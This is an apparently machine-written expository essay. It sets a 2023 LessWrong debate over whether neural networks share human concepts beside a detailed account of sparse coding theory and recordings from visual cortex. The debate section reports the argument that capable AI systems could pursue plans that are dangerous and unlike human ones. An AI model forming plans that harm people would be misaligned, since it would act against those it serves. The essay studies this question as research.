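# Do neural networks learn human-like concepts? Sparse coding, representational convergence and the danger of sampled plans

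## The dispute and the three claims it runs together

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns from examples. Its design is loosely based on the brain. Many simple units pass numbers to one another along connections, and training changes the strengths of those connections. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are neural networks, and so are most programs that recognise objects in photographs. Whether such networks learn to categorise the world the way people do is an open question. It interests neuroscientists because a network that resembled the brain closely enough could serve as a model of the brain. Researchers who study the risks of AI also ask it, because a system that works with concepts no human has might produce plans no human would expect.

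Specialists disagree about whether neural networks learn human-like concepts. *Do deep neural networks have brain-like representations?*, a literature review on the forum LessWrong, mostly describes their disagreements over how closely the internal workings of networks match those of brains. They disagree partly because people use the word "representation" for several things that do not always occur together.

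### Activations, representations, features and concepts

A neural network receives a photograph of a coffee cup as a grid of numbers that give the brightness of each pixel. Each unit in the first layer multiplies those numbers by its weights (the strengths of its connections), adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that replaces negative sums with zero. The result is the unit's activation, a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b), where the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, b is a constant that the network also learns, and f is that function. The next layer takes these activations as its inputs, and so on up to the output, which might be the word "cup". During training, an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly, in whichever direction reduces the error of the output.

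The network's representation of the cup is the whole pattern of activations it produces in response to the cup. For a layer of 1,000 units, this is a list of 1,000 numbers, called a vector. Neuroscientists use the word "representation" in much the same way. *Sparse coding* (Foldiak and Endres, 2008) describes information in the brain as a pattern of activation across a large population of neurons, and a neural code as the rule that determines which pattern goes with which item. The cup therefore also has a representation in the visual cortex of anyone who looks at it. Researchers can't match the two patterns number for number, because unit 17 of the network has no corresponding neuron, but they can compare the relations between patterns. If a cup and a bowl produce similar patterns in the brain, and a cup and a shoe do not, researchers can check whether the same is true in the network.

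A feature is some property of the input that a unit responds to, such as the curved edge of the cup's handle. Often the network represents a feature with a direction in activation space rather than a single unit. This direction is a fixed weighted sum of many activations that goes up when a handle is in view and down when it is not. Networks that learn from images tend to represent edges and simple shapes in the early layers and more abstract properties in deeper ones. *The case for Claude and ChatGPT having subjective experiences*, a forum essay that relies on this finding, notes that the human visual system has a similar hierarchy.

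A concept is a way of grouping things that a system uses to infer, generalise and act. Someone who has the concept of a cup groups a mug with a paper cup, expects a cup to hold coffee and to spill it if tipped, still counts it as a cup after the handle breaks off, and reaches for a jam jar when all the cups are dirty. A network could have a feature that reliably detects handles, or even a direction in its activations that tracks cups in general, and still lack most of the other abilities that make up the concept.

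Researchers often, and understandably, treat these three claims as one. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2025), a paper by a large group of neuroscientists, psychologists and machine-learning researchers, opens with the remark that brains and artificial systems form representations they can use to categorise, reason, plan, navigate and decide. That is true, and it is why people care about representations, but the remark uses one word for both the pattern of activity and everything a system does with that pattern.

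### The exchange of 2023

In April 2023 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, posted *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* on LessWrong. Bensinger used AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that can do science at least as well as people can across the sciences. One of his ten reasons was the claim that machine learning is heading towards systems whose plans are more like random draws from all the plans that would work than like the plans of very clever humans.

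Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, had objected on Twitter to an earlier draft, and Bensinger copied the objection into the comments. Pope doubted that a general intelligence could run on principles very different from those of the brain, and thought that current machine learning had already arrived at similar ones. The argument that followed was at first about inductive bias, a learner's tendency to settle on some solutions rather than others that fit its data equally well. A LessWrong user called dxu asked whether the differences between the biases of networks and people were enough reason to doubt that a network would come up with the same kinds of plans as people. Pope answered that inductive biases also differ from one person to the next without making people's values alien to one another, and that training on human data passes on some human biases. He wrote that a proper case for convergence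 would take a whole post, and that he expected it to show a small or moderate advantage for his side, with unclear implications for alignment (getting AI systems to want what people want them to want).

Jacob Cannell was much less cautious. He had been writing about neuroscience and AI safety for over a decade; *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* dates his early posts to between 2010 and 2015. In the thread he claimed to have made the case in 2015. He was almost certainly referring to *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, which treats the brain as a general-purpose learner, in contrast to the older idea that the mind is made up of specialised modules, each shaped by evolution. If the brain is a general learner, its contents depend heavily on what it learns from, and a different general learner given the same material might end up with much the same contents.

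Cannell's comments applied this to LLMs. He argued that networks and brains learn from basically the same data with similar training objectives, so they arrive at very similar internal models. In his view, LLMs come to have the same internal representations as the language areas of the cortex, pick up human cognitive biases and limitations, and develop human-like abilities as they grow. He called them "extremely human, not alien at all", but added that this did not make them safe, only that if they were dangerous, it would not be because they were alien.

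The reply, which judging by the thread also seems to be dxu's, was that this argument would apply equally to AIXI, an idealised learner with unlimited computing power that nobody would expect to think like a person. Similar data and objectives are therefore not enough. Somebody has to examine the representations themselves and verify that they are isomorphic to human ones, meaning that their parts correspond and stand in the same relations. Dxu knew of no study that did this satisfactorily, and had skimmed the papers that Cannell cited elsewhere. On dxu's reading, most of them either did not claim that AI systems think like humans or claimed it without adequate support.

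Cannell answered that such work had been going on for a decade or more, dating back at least to sparse coding as an explanation for V1, the primary visual cortex, which is the first part of the cortex to process visual input. In this theory, V1 represents each image with a few active elements out of a large set. Cannell conceded that the biggest LLMs were now in somewhat different territory, more like a human cortex after thousands of years of training.

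At this point the two discovered that they had been using "internal representations" to mean different things. Dxu had meant the concepts a model learns, and whether those concepts have close counterparts in human thought. Dxu was willing to grant that evolution had found something like sparse coding before engineers did, but didn't think it followed that two systems with statistically similar encoding schemes end up with similar concepts. Dxu thought concepts were what mattered for predicting what kinds of plans a system would produce and whether they would be unusually dangerous by human standards. To dxu, Cannell seemed to be starting from a weak premise about how learners encode things and concluding that "these systems will be aligned".

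Cannell's closing summary shows that this last charge was not quite fair. He argued that artificial and biological networks converge in their internal representations, partly because physics allows only a narrow set of efficient designs and partly because LLMs learn from the output of human brains. He concluded that there is no problem of "alien thoughts". But he added that neither convergence nor the absence of alien thoughts is sufficient for alignment, since humans share a kind of brain and are not reliably aligned with one another. He wrote that even two agents with exactly the same model of the world could have different goals, make different plans and end up killing each other.

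Cannell and dxu agree that shared concepts would not by themselves make a system safe, but they disagree about whether the concepts are shared. Cannell's conclusion about alien thoughts concerns concepts, while the study he named when dxu pressed him is about the earliest stage of cortical vision, where a neuron responds to a stripe at a certain tilt in a certain place, whether the stripe belongs to a cup or a zebra. He offered sparse coding as the start of a line of research and had other evidence in mind, above all the comparisons between LLMs and the language areas. But his answer does not explain why similar stripe detectors would be evidence of similar concepts.

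A side argument in the same thread shows what each camp thinks makes a mind alien. Another participant, who sided with dxu, expected LLMs to be more alien than actual aliens, and argued that alien children raised on Earth with human television, the internet and video games would be closer to us than an LLM is. Cannell replied that such children would be mostly earthlings in alien bodies, provided their brains were roughly similar in size to ours and had evolved in a reasonably parallel way. In his view, a mind is mainly what it has learned, and the hardware matters less. His opponents thought that much of what makes people human lies in the machinery that does the learning, and measurements of V1 could not settle that disagreement.

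### From similar codes to safe plans

Put end to end, the inference under dispute looks like this:

1. Networks and brains encode the same inputs in similar ways.
2. So they have similar concepts.
3. So they come up with similar plans.
4. So the plans of a capable AI carry no unusual danger.

Nobody in the thread defended the whole chain. Cannell said that networks and brains share both codes and concepts, but denied that this was enough for safety. Dxu accepted that the codes are somewhat similar, but saw no reason to infer shared concepts from that. Each step is still worth testing separately, because each needs a different kind of evidence, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for the next.

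Similarity of encoding can mean that two systems use the same kind of code, or that they respond to the same inputs with similar patterns of activity. Sparse coding is a claim about the kind of code. To support it, researchers need to use the theory to predict what neurons in V1 respond to, test the predictions against recordings, and check that rival theories do worse. Cannell's claim about LLMs and the language areas is about patterns of activity. Testing it requires recordings from brains and networks on the same sentences. It also requires a baseline, since any two systems that receive the same sentences will show some resemblance because the sentences differ from one another.

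Some evidence of this kind supports Cannell. *Language models resemble more than just language cortex*, a forum post about recent neuroscience, reports that signals in language models correlate with signals in the brain's language network, and treats this as a sign that the technology is profoundly brain-like. But the correlation peaks fairly early in training. After that, the models keep improving at their tasks while their match with the language network does not improve. The correlation therefore doesn't measure what they learn later in training, which may well be when the abilities that worry people develop.

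Showing that a network's codes amount to concepts requires testing what the network does, especially with inputs unlike those it learned from. Labelling ordinary cups correctly is not enough. Researchers can test whether the network groups a cup with a jar when the question is what will hold soup, and with a saucer when the question is what belongs on the tea table. They can also test how it treats a cup with a hole in the bottom. Another test is to change the activations along the "cup" direction and check whether the network's inferences about spilling and drinking change too. If they do not, the direction is a feature that an outsider can read but the network does not use. Dxu's demand for an isomorphism is probably too strict here, since two people might fail to meet it. Experiments can instead measure how far concepts agree and identify the inputs on which they differ.

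Having human-like concepts doesn't guarantee human-like plans, because people who share every relevant concept can still plan differently. Two housemates may understand cups equally well while one washes up and the other takes somebody else's clean cup. To compare plans, researchers would have to give people and a system the same task, then look at how often each candidate plan comes up and which plans remain after selection for success. A system could generate the same candidates as people, equally often, and still end up with different plans if it searched through far more candidates than any person would or judged them by a different standard.

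The final step depends on what "unusual" means. Dxu measured it against the plans humans tend to produce, which include wars and frauds. Evidence that an AI plans as people do would therefore show at most that it is about as dangerous as people with the same abilities and reach. How reassuring that is depends on how much ability and reach the system has.

A break somewhere in the chain would remove one reason for thinking AI plans are safe, but it would not show that they are dangerous. Cannell had another reason for thinking them safe. An LLM learns from written human thought, he pointed out, which already contains plans and value judgements, so the model can take them over directly, and developers can steer it by choosing the training data. This argument does not depend on the codes in V1. He thought it made the situation much more hopeful, without guaranteeing anything. Bensinger's post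 had already given the opposing view, that a system no more has to be human to model humans than it has to be a cloud to model clouds. Choosing between the two views would require seeing what a model's plans look like on tasks for which the human record contains no successful plan to copy.

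## How sparse coding derives the features of visual cortex

Sparse coding, which Cannell named when dxu pressed him for evidence, is a theory about cells that physiologists had described more than thirty years earlier. Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, reported recordings from forty cats. They lowered a fine tungsten electrode into the cortex of an anaesthetised cat that faced a screen 1.5 metres away. They then projected spots, slits and edges of white light onto the screen until the cell at the electrode's tip changed its firing rate. A cell's receptive field is the region where light can change the cell's firing rate.

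Visual signals pass through the retina and a relay station, the lateral geniculate body, before they reach the cortex. Cells there have round receptive fields. Light in the centre excites the cell and light in the surrounding ring inhibits it, or the other way round. A slit of light across such a field produces roughly the same response at any tilt.

In the cortex, Hubel and Wiesel classed 233 of their 303 cells as "simple". A simple cell's receptive field has excitatory and inhibitory regions side by side, with straight, parallel borders between them. Typically, a narrow excitatory strip has an inhibitory region on each side. More light on the strip makes the cell fire more, light on the flanks reduces its firing, and uniform light over the whole field has almost no effect. The best stimulus is therefore a slit of light that just covers the strip. Turning the slit by more than 5 to 10 degrees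 usually weakened the response greatly or abolished it. Other simple cells responded best to an edge, with light on one side and dark on the other.

The two physiologists could usually use a map made with small spots to predict, at least roughly, how a simple cell would respond to other shapes. They could not do this for the other 70 cells, which they called "complex". A complex cell might respond to a horizontal slit almost anywhere within a fairly large area. The split between the two groups is somewhat uncertain, because they studied 117 of the simple cells mainly with moving stimuli and thought some of these might turn out to have complex properties. *Receptive fields and functional architecture of monkey striate cortex* (Hubel and Wiesel, 1968) showed that monkeys have the same kinds of cell, though the monkeys' receptive fields are smaller on average and more sensitive to tilt.

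Vision scientists describe the receptive field of a simple cell as localised, oriented and band-pass. This means that the cell responds to a small part of the visual field, and most strongly to stripes with a certain tilt and about a certain width.

### Redundancy in natural images

None of this explains why the cortex contains such cells. Barlow (1961), in *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, compared the physiologists of the time to someone who examines a wing without knowing that birds fly. Such a person could describe the feathers and muscles in detail without understanding what they are for. A wing holds a bird up by pushing air downwards, and Barlow wanted an equally short statement of what a sensory relay does.

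He proposed that early sensory neurons remove redundancy, the part of a message that a receiver could have guessed from the rest. Natural images are highly redundant. *Natural Image Statistics and Neural Representation* (Simoncelli and Olshausen, 2001) describes an experiment in which Daniel Kersten asked people to fill in missing pixels in a picture with sixteen shades of grey. Specifying one of sixteen shades takes four bits, but people guessed well enough for Kersten to estimate that a pixel carried only about 1.4 bits of information.

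The general idea that a group of neurons should convey as much as possible with the resources it has became known as efficient coding. It implies that each neuron should make good use of its range of responses and that no two should repeat each other. Simoncelli and Olshausen point out that this is not yet a testable hypothesis, because a code that is efficient for one set of inputs may be inefficient for another. A theorist also has to specify which environment shaped the neurons, over what period, and which neurons are supposed to be efficient.

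Field (1987), in *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties*, chose an environment and tested some codes on it. He used six photographs of scenes in England and Greece that contained no buildings or roads. For the neurons he used Gabor filters, small striped patches with the formula

g(x, y) = exp(−x²/2W² − y²/2L²) · cos(2πfx + θ).

The cosine makes stripes of frequency f, and the exponential fades them out over a width W and a length L. Field varied how selective the filters were for tilt and stripe width while keeping the number of filters equal to the number of pixels. Settings like those of mammalian simple cells suited the photographs well. A small share of the filters carried most of the information about a scene, and the rest barely responded. He noted that the same filters would be a poor choice for many other kinds of image.

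Field did not regard six photographs as proof. He had also started from filters shaped roughly like the receptive fields of simple cells, so his result showed that simple cells suit natural scenes but left open whether their properties could be derived from natural scenes alone.

### The model and its cost

In 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, put that to the test with a program that had to find its own filters. The program treats a small patch of an image, I, as a sum of simpler pictures:

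I = a₁φ₁ + a₂φ₂ + … + aₙφₙ + noise.

Each φ is a picture the same size as the patch, and together the φ's make up the dictionary. The coefficients, the a's, are the amounts of each φ in a patch. The dictionary is the same for every patch, while the coefficients vary. Any difference between the patch and the sum counts as noise.

A good code should reproduce the patch accurately with few active elements, and the program trades one against the other by minimising a cost:

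E = ½ ‖I − Σ aᵢφᵢ‖² + λ Σ |aᵢ|.

The first term is half the squared error, summed over all pixels. The second is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, multiplied by a constant λ that sets the strength of this penalty. (The original papers leave out the half, which only changes the scale of λ.) Olshausen and Field tried three penalties and found that all three gave qualitatively similar dictionaries. The run they reported in detail used log(1 + a²) in place of |a|.

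The penalty must be lower for codes that concentrate their activity in fewer coefficients. Suppose one code has the coefficients 1 and 0, and another has about 0.71 and 0.71. The sum of squares is 1 for both, so a penalty on squares would be the same for each. The sum of absolute values is 1 for the first code and about 1.41 for the second, so a penalty on absolute values is lower for the sparser code.

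To minimise the cost, the program runs one procedure inside another. The inner step holds the dictionary fixed and finds the best coefficients for one patch. Each coefficient moves according to

change in aᵢ ∝ bᵢ − Σⱼ Cᵢⱼaⱼ − λ·sign(aᵢ).

Here bᵢ measures how well element i matches the patch, and Cᵢⱼ measures how much elements i and j overlap. A match with the image therefore raises an element's coefficient, while any active element that already accounts for the same part of the image lowers it. The last term pushes every coefficient towards zero. An inactive element stays off if it matches the unexplained part of the patch by less than λ.

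The outer step adjusts the dictionary after the program has coded a batch of patches:

change in φᵢ ∝ average of aᵢ × (I − Î),

where Î is the reconstruction. Each element takes on a little of whatever the code missed while that element was active. The program also has to control the size of the elements, since otherwise it could double every φ and halve every a, which would leave the picture unchanged and cut the penalty in half. Olshausen and Field rescaled the elements as they went along so that the coefficients all kept the same variance.

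In both steps, a unit needs only local information, namely its own input, inhibition from the units it overlaps with, and the error that remains, so a network of neurons could in principle run something like this. Perrinet (2015), in *Sparse models for Computer Vision*, describes the two steps as one optimisation on two time scales, in which the model codes each image quickly and changes the connections between neurons slowly. He warns that such models are quite abstract, because they assume neurons can compute fairly complicated quantities such as gradients.

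### The penalty as a prior

The cost can also be derived from a probability model, as Olshausen (1996) showed in *Learning Linear, Sparse, Factorial Codes*, following a suggestion by George Harpur and Richard Prager. In this model, each patch is a sum of the elements in random amounts, plus Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with variance σ². The probability of each amount a is proportional to exp(−β|a|), which has a sharp peak at zero and long tails, so most elements are absent or nearly absent from any given patch and a few are strongly present. The negative logarithm of the joint probability of the patch and the amounts, multiplied by σ², equals the cost E plus a constant, with λ = σ²β.

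On this reading, the inner step finds the most probable explanation of a patch. λ should be higher when images are noisier, because a faint match is then more likely to be due to chance, and when causes are rarer. The outer step looks for the dictionary that makes the whole set of images most likely. An exact version would consider every possible set of coefficients for every patch, weighted by its probability. No computer can do that sum for a realistic dictionary, so the algorithm uses only the most probable set. Olshausen argued that this is a reasonable approximation when the noise is low.

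The same framework connects sparse coding to factor analysis, a method psychologists use to explain test scores by a few underlying abilities. Factor analysis uses the same equation, but its hidden causes follow a bell curve and are fewer than the measurements. In *Representation Learning*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2019) present sparse coding as a modified factor analysis in which the dictionary may hold more causes than there are pixels, but only a few are active at once. They note that with the absolute-value penalty, the inner step is the Lasso, a standard regression method that sets most coefficients to zero. Lasso users normally choose the explanatory variables in advance, whereas sparse coding has to learn them.

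### A worked example

Take an image of two pixels, both with brightness 1, so the input is (1, 1). The dictionary has three elements, each of length 1: (1, 0) for the first pixel alone, (0, 1) for the second pixel alone, and (1, 1)/√2, or about (0.71, 0.71), for both pixels together. Let λ be 0.2.

| Elements used | Coefficients | Half squared error | Penalty | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
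| First two, exact copy | 1 and 1 | 0.000 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| First two, best values | 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.040 | 0.320 | 0.360 |
| Third, exact copy | 1.414 | 0.000 | 0.283 | 0.283 |
| Third, best value | 1.214 | 0.020 | 0.243 | 0.263 |

The third element gives a lower objective, about 0.263, than the first two together, which give 0.36. In both cases the best code produces a slightly dim copy of the image, because removing the remaining error would increase the activity penalty by more than it reduced the error term.

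Adding some of the first or second element to the winning code would not help. The code leaves about 0.14 of each pixel unexplained, so the remainder's match with each of these elements is also about 0.14. That is below λ, so both coefficients stay at zero. If the penalty were instead 0.2 times the sum of the squared coefficients, the best code would use all three elements, with coefficients of about 0.42, 0.42 and 0.59.

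If the input is instead (1, 0.9), the best code still uses only the third element, now with a coefficient of 1.14, and leaves a remainder of about (0.19, 0.09). The outer step adds a fraction of that remainder to the element. With a step size of 0.1 and the length set back to 1, the element becomes about (0.713, 0.702), which turns it slightly towards the input. Over many inputs, elements turn towards combinations of pixels that often occur together.

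### What the dictionary learned

Olshausen and Field took their training data from ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest, each 512 by 512 pixels. Before training, they filtered the photographs to balance coarse and fine detail, because broad differences in brightness account for most of the variance in a natural scene, and a program that minimises squared error would mainly fit those differences. The filter also removed the very finest detail, where the square grid of pixels produces artefacts.

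The program received patches of 16 by 16 pixels cut from these photographs. Its dictionary had 192 elements, all of which began as random values. The program updated the dictionary after every 100 patches, and the dictionary stabilized after about 4,000 updates, or 400,000 patches.

By then nearly every element had become a small striped patch. Most were localised (limited to part of the 16-by-16 square), oriented (tilted at a definite angle) and band-pass (with stripes of a certain width). Together they covered the range of positions, tilts and scales. A few elements instead represented very broad variations in brightness and spread over a larger area. *Natural image statistics and efficient coding* (Olshausen and Field, 1996) shows a second run, using 144 elements and patches of 12 by 12 pixels, with much the same result.

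A dictionary element need not look like a receptive field, because the element is the pattern that a unit contributes to the reconstruction, while a receptive field is the pattern of light that drives a cell. Olshausen and Field therefore probed their units with single spots at every position, much as a physiologist maps a cell, and found that the resulting receptive fields closely resembled the elements. The elements were selective for a range of stripe widths spanning 1.1 octaves on average (an octave is a doubling), compared with about 1.5 for simple cells. They were 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2 for simple cells. Olshausen and Field still considered the match reasonable. Later researchers made more demanding comparisons with recorded neurons and with rival theories.

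Training also made the code sparser. The kurtosis of the coefficients, which is high when a distribution has a sharp peak and long tails, rose from 7 with the original random dictionary to 20 after training. It was already 7 before training because the penalty makes any code somewhat sparse. The reconstruction error was still 10 per cent of the variance of the images.

Olshausen and Field checked that their algorithm doesn't turn every input into striped patches by testing it on artificial images whose ingredients they knew. When they built the images from a few isolated bright pixels, the algorithm learned single pixels. When they used a few gratings (regular stripes that run right across the image), it learned gratings, and when they used Gabor patches, it learned those. The stripes in the main result therefore reflect something about photographs of the natural world. This gives some support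 to Cannell's claim that the data shape what a learner ends up with, at least for a simple learner and very simple features.

### Why principal components come out as gratings

Earlier researchers had tried to derive receptive fields from natural images with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the pattern along which the images vary most, then the pattern at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variance, and so on. It uses only the correlations between pairs of pixels. Olshausen and Field applied it to patches of 8 by 8 pixels and got 64 components that extend over the whole patch, hardly any of which look like a receptive field in the cortex.

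The principal components of natural images are gratings because the images have much the same statistics everywhere. Two pixels that are five apart are about equally correlated in the top left corner of a photograph and in the middle, so the table of correlations depends only on the displacement between pixels. Multiplying a picture by that table replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of the pixels around it, using the same weights at every position. If the picture is a grating, the result is the same grating, stronger or weaker, because shifted copies of a sine wave add up to a sine wave of the same frequency. A principal component is defined as a pattern that the table changes only in strength, so gratings are principal components, as Simoncelli and Olshausen explain. The variance of each one is the power of the images at that frequency. In a small patch, the borders distort the gratings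 somewhat, but the components still fill the patch.

Pairwise correlations also miss the structure that produces edges. Any image is a sum of gratings, and a sharp edge appears where gratings of many frequencies line up so that they all change from dark to light at the same point. The correlations depend only on how strong each grating is, not on how the gratings line up. Olshausen and Field report that scrambling the alignment, which destroys every edge, leaves the principal components looking identical.

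In their companion paper they made the same point with a picture of squiggly lines. They measured the joint statistics of all pairs of pixels up to eight pixels apart and synthesised a new image with the same statistics. The new image had no lines, because a method has to consider at least three points at once to detect a line. When they instead matched the statistics of whole three-by-three blocks of pixels, the new image had short oriented strokes like those of the original.

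The sparse penalty favors features that resemble short pieces of edges. When the rim of a cup crosses an image patch, it changes many pixels together. Representing it with single pixels takes many active coefficients. Gratings also take many, because many frequencies must add up to form the edge and cancel out everywhere else. One short stripe at the right position and tilt can represent most of the edge. Since an edge is equally likely to appear anywhere, the dictionary ends up with similar stripes at many positions.

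### What the model anticipated

Researchers had recorded the features of V1 before sparse coding reproduced them. Hubel and Wiesel published their first paper on receptive fields in the cat's cortex in 1959, and the sparse coding model appeared in 1996. Olshausen and Field's *Nature* paper begins with the three properties they wanted to reproduce and lists earlier attempts that had failed to produce all three. When researchers try a series of objectives until one gives a result they already know, the match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

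It is still good evidence, because the model received only filtered photographs, an objective function and a random dictionary, not the recordings. Its designers chose the penalty, the value of λ, the patch size and the filter, but none of these choices specifies edges or favours one orientation over another. In that sense the model derives the features of simple cells, whereas a curve fitted to the recordings would only describe them.

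Dxu conceded in the 2023 thread that evolution found something like sparse coding before engineers did. This assumes that V1 uses a sparse code, which the resemblance between the model's striped patches and those in V1 cannot establish. Other objectives might produce the same patches, and Olshausen and Field themselves expected that a search for statistically independent responses would do so. After the sparse coding model appeared, engineers found similar filters in the early layers of networks trained to recognise objects, often without a sparse penalty.

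A year after the *Nature* paper, Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, extended the theory to dictionaries with more elements than the input has dimensions. The elements then overlap, so several of them could describe the same stripe, and the penalty selects only the ones needed. A unit may therefore not respond to a stripe it matches fairly well, because another unit matches it better. Its response then differs from a plain weighted sum of the pixels. Physiologists had already noticed small differences of this kind in simple cells. Olshausen and Field proposed competition between units as a possible explanation and made further predictions for experimenters to test.

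The 1996 model did not explain several other findings from physiology. Some simple cells respond to a slit moving in one direction but not in the opposite direction, but the model was trained only on still images. It also did not produce complex cells or anything like the neurons at later stages of the visual system, whose responses depend much more on whole objects. Olshausen and Field listed these as open problems. They hoped that the statistical structure that remained after sparse coding might explain the later stages, and that the theory could then predict receptive fields nobody had yet recorded.

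## How well sparse coding fits recorded neurons

Olshausen and Field compared their model with simple cells mainly by eye and by two averages, but two populations with the same average can still differ a great deal. Later researchers compared whole populations of shapes, measured how sparse V1 activity is, and tested how well the theory's features predict the responses of single neurons.

### The shapes of the receptive fields

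Ringach (2002), in *Spatial Structure and Symmetry of Simple-Cell Receptive Fields*, recorded from simple cells in anaesthetised macaques while a screen showed a rapid series of gratings with random tilts, stripe widths and positions. To estimate each cell's receptive field, he measured how strongly its firing depended on each grating and added the gratings together in those proportions. The eyes must keep still for this to work, because a shift of a thirtieth of a degree can spoil the estimate. Ringach discarded 37 of his 107 measurements because they did not look stable enough, which left 70 cells.

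Gabor filters described most of these cells well. Ringach reduced each filter to two numbers, Wf and Lf (in the notation of Field's formula), the width and length of the window in stripe cycles. Nearly all of a filter lies within 2W of its centre, so it spans about 4Wf cycles. A cell with Wf = 0.1 has room for less than one stripe, and if Lf is also small, its receptive field is a blob. A cell with Wf = 0.5 has room for two light and two dark stripes.

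The 70 cells lay roughly along a curve from blobs to fields with several long stripes. Olshausen supplied the sparse coding model's receptive fields for comparison, and most had more stripes than the monkeys' cells. Hardly any were blobs, although blobs are common in monkey V1. The model did reproduce one detail, in that its units, like the monkeys' sharply tuned cells, tended to have a light strip beside a dark one, as at an edge, rather than a strip with matching flanks.

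Ringach thought it was too early to reject the theory. The shapes it predicts depend on which photographs researchers use, how they filter them before training and which algorithm they choose, and nobody had explored these choices thoroughly.

Rehn and Sommer (2007) got a better match by changing the penalty. The original penalty limits the total amount of activity, whereas theirs limits the number of active units. If each active unit adds a fixed penalty of λ, a coefficient of 0.1 is penalized as much as a coefficient of 3. Under the original penalty, the first would add 0.1λ and the second 3λ. The new penalty therefore discourages weak contributions but allows strong ones. Zylberberg, Murphy and DeWeese (2011), in *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons*, report that Rehn and Sommer's network learned small blobs, Gabor-like patches and long edge detectors,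 in quantitative agreement with recordings from V1. However, the new penalty makes the best code much harder to find. Perrinet notes that the problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

Zylberberg and colleagues doubted that the cortex could run either model. The original rule for updating the dictionary is local only if something delivers the reconstruction error to every connection, and calculating that error takes the activities and weights of all the other units. They built a network of 1,536 units that communicate by all-or-nothing spikes and learn by three simpler rules:

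- A connection from a pixel to a unit changes according to the activity of that pixel and that unit.
- Inhibition between two units increases if they fire together too often.
- A unit's threshold rises if the unit fires more than a target rate.

After training on patches of 256 pixels, the network used about 75 spikes on average to represent a patch. Zylberberg and colleagues then compared 299 of the network's receptive fields with 116 of the 250 in Ringach's macaque dataset, using only fields that a Gabor filter could describe. The network's fields covered the whole range of shapes found in the monkeys. This does not show that blobs are as common in the network as in monkeys, and the comparison left out more than half of the monkeys' fields. Ringach's data were also already public, so the match was not a blind prediction.

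Other changes to the objective also help. Huml, Tasissa and Ba (*Sparse, Geometric Autoencoder Models of V1*, 2023) penalised each unit more heavily the further its element was from the input image, which produced more blobs and a more varied mix of symmetries. They also describe a model by Yerxa and Simoncelli that does not reconstruct images but still produces more varied shapes than the original sparse coding model. The mismatch Ringach found is therefore evidence against the 1996 version of the theory, but the better fit of later models doesn't show that V1 uses a sparse code.

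A harder test is to change what a young animal sees and check whether its receptive fields change as the theory predicts. *Sparse Coding Can Predict Primary Visual Cortex Receptive Field Changes* (Hunt, Dayan and Goodhill, 2013) applied three sparse coding models to six kinds of abnormal rearing. In every condition, all three models reproduced the changes physiologists had observed. This supports the idea that visual experience shapes the features of V1, and it is stronger evidence than another match to normally reared animals. It doesn't show which algorithm V1 uses, because the three models did about equally well.

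### How sparse the activity is

A model can produce the right receptive fields by a procedure the brain doesn't use, so physiologists have also measured the activity itself. Lifetime sparseness describes one neuron's responses to many images, and population sparseness describes many neurons' responses to one image. A common measure for both is

S = [1 − (mean of r)² / (mean of r²)] / (1 − 1/N),

where the r's are the responses and N is how many there are. If four neurons respond to an image with strengths 1, 1, 1 and 1, S is 0. Responses of 2, 2, 0 and 0 give 0.67, and responses of 4, 0, 0 and 0 give 1.

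*Sparse Coding and Decorrelation in Primary Visual Cortex During Natural Vision* (Vinje and Gallant, 2000) reported recordings from awake macaques that either looked freely at natural scenes or saw stimuli that simulated natural viewing. When the stimulus also covered the area around a neuron's receptive field, the neuron became more selective, the population response became sparser, and pairs of neurons became much less correlated. Sparse coding offers an explanation, because a larger image activates more competing units. *Visual Nonclassical Receptive Field Effects Emerge from Sparse Coding* (Zhu and Rozell, 2013) found that a single sparse coding model reproduces a wide variety of these surround effects.

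Newer methods record from far more cells. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes in the V1 superficial layer*, used a protein that makes active cells glow to observe individual cells across a large population in awake macaques. They considered the population code extremely sparse. *Latency shortening with enhanced sparseness and responsiveness in V1* reports that the lifetime sparseness in that study was more moderate, averaging 0.49 in one monkey and 0.41 in the other. Its own values were somewhat higher, which it attributes partly to larger images. It also found that cells were more selective when an animal moved its eyes around an image than when the image first flashed up.

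Neurons also differ in how sparsely they respond. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, a more recent study, recorded 453 V1 neurons in two macaques viewing naturalistic images and found a continuum of sparseness rather than one typical level.

All these measurements lack a reference point, because sparse coding theory doesn't specify how high S has to be. Any selective neuron will be silent most of the time, whatever purpose its selectivity serves. Berkes, White and Fiser (2009) avoided this problem in *No evidence for active sparsification in the visual cortex* by comparing sparseness between conditions. They reasoned that if learning makes V1 sparser, sparseness should increase as a young animal gains visual experience. They first checked this reasoning on a sparse coding model with 48 units, and its sparseness did increase during training.

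In ferrets, sparseness instead decreased with age. Berkes and colleagues recorded from V1 in 15 animals, aged from about 29 days, when their eyes open, to 151 days, while the animals watched scenes from a film. Lifetime sparseness and two measures of population sparseness had rank correlations with age of −0.65, −0.75 and −0.79. Statistical dependence between the recorded signals increased with age.

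A second experiment tested whether competition between neurons keeps the code sparse. If an input of 2 equals x₁ + 1.3x₂, either unit can account for it alone (x₁ = 2 or x₂ = 1.54), but without competition both tend to respond. Weakening the connections between units in the model made its code less sparse. Berkes and colleagues expected anaesthesia to do the same in V1, because earlier studies had found that low doses of isoflurane disrupt signals within the cortex but leave its visual input mostly intact. They recorded 39 units in three rats, awake and at four depths of anaesthesia, while a film of a walk in the woods played. Sparseness instead increased under anaesthesia on all three measures.

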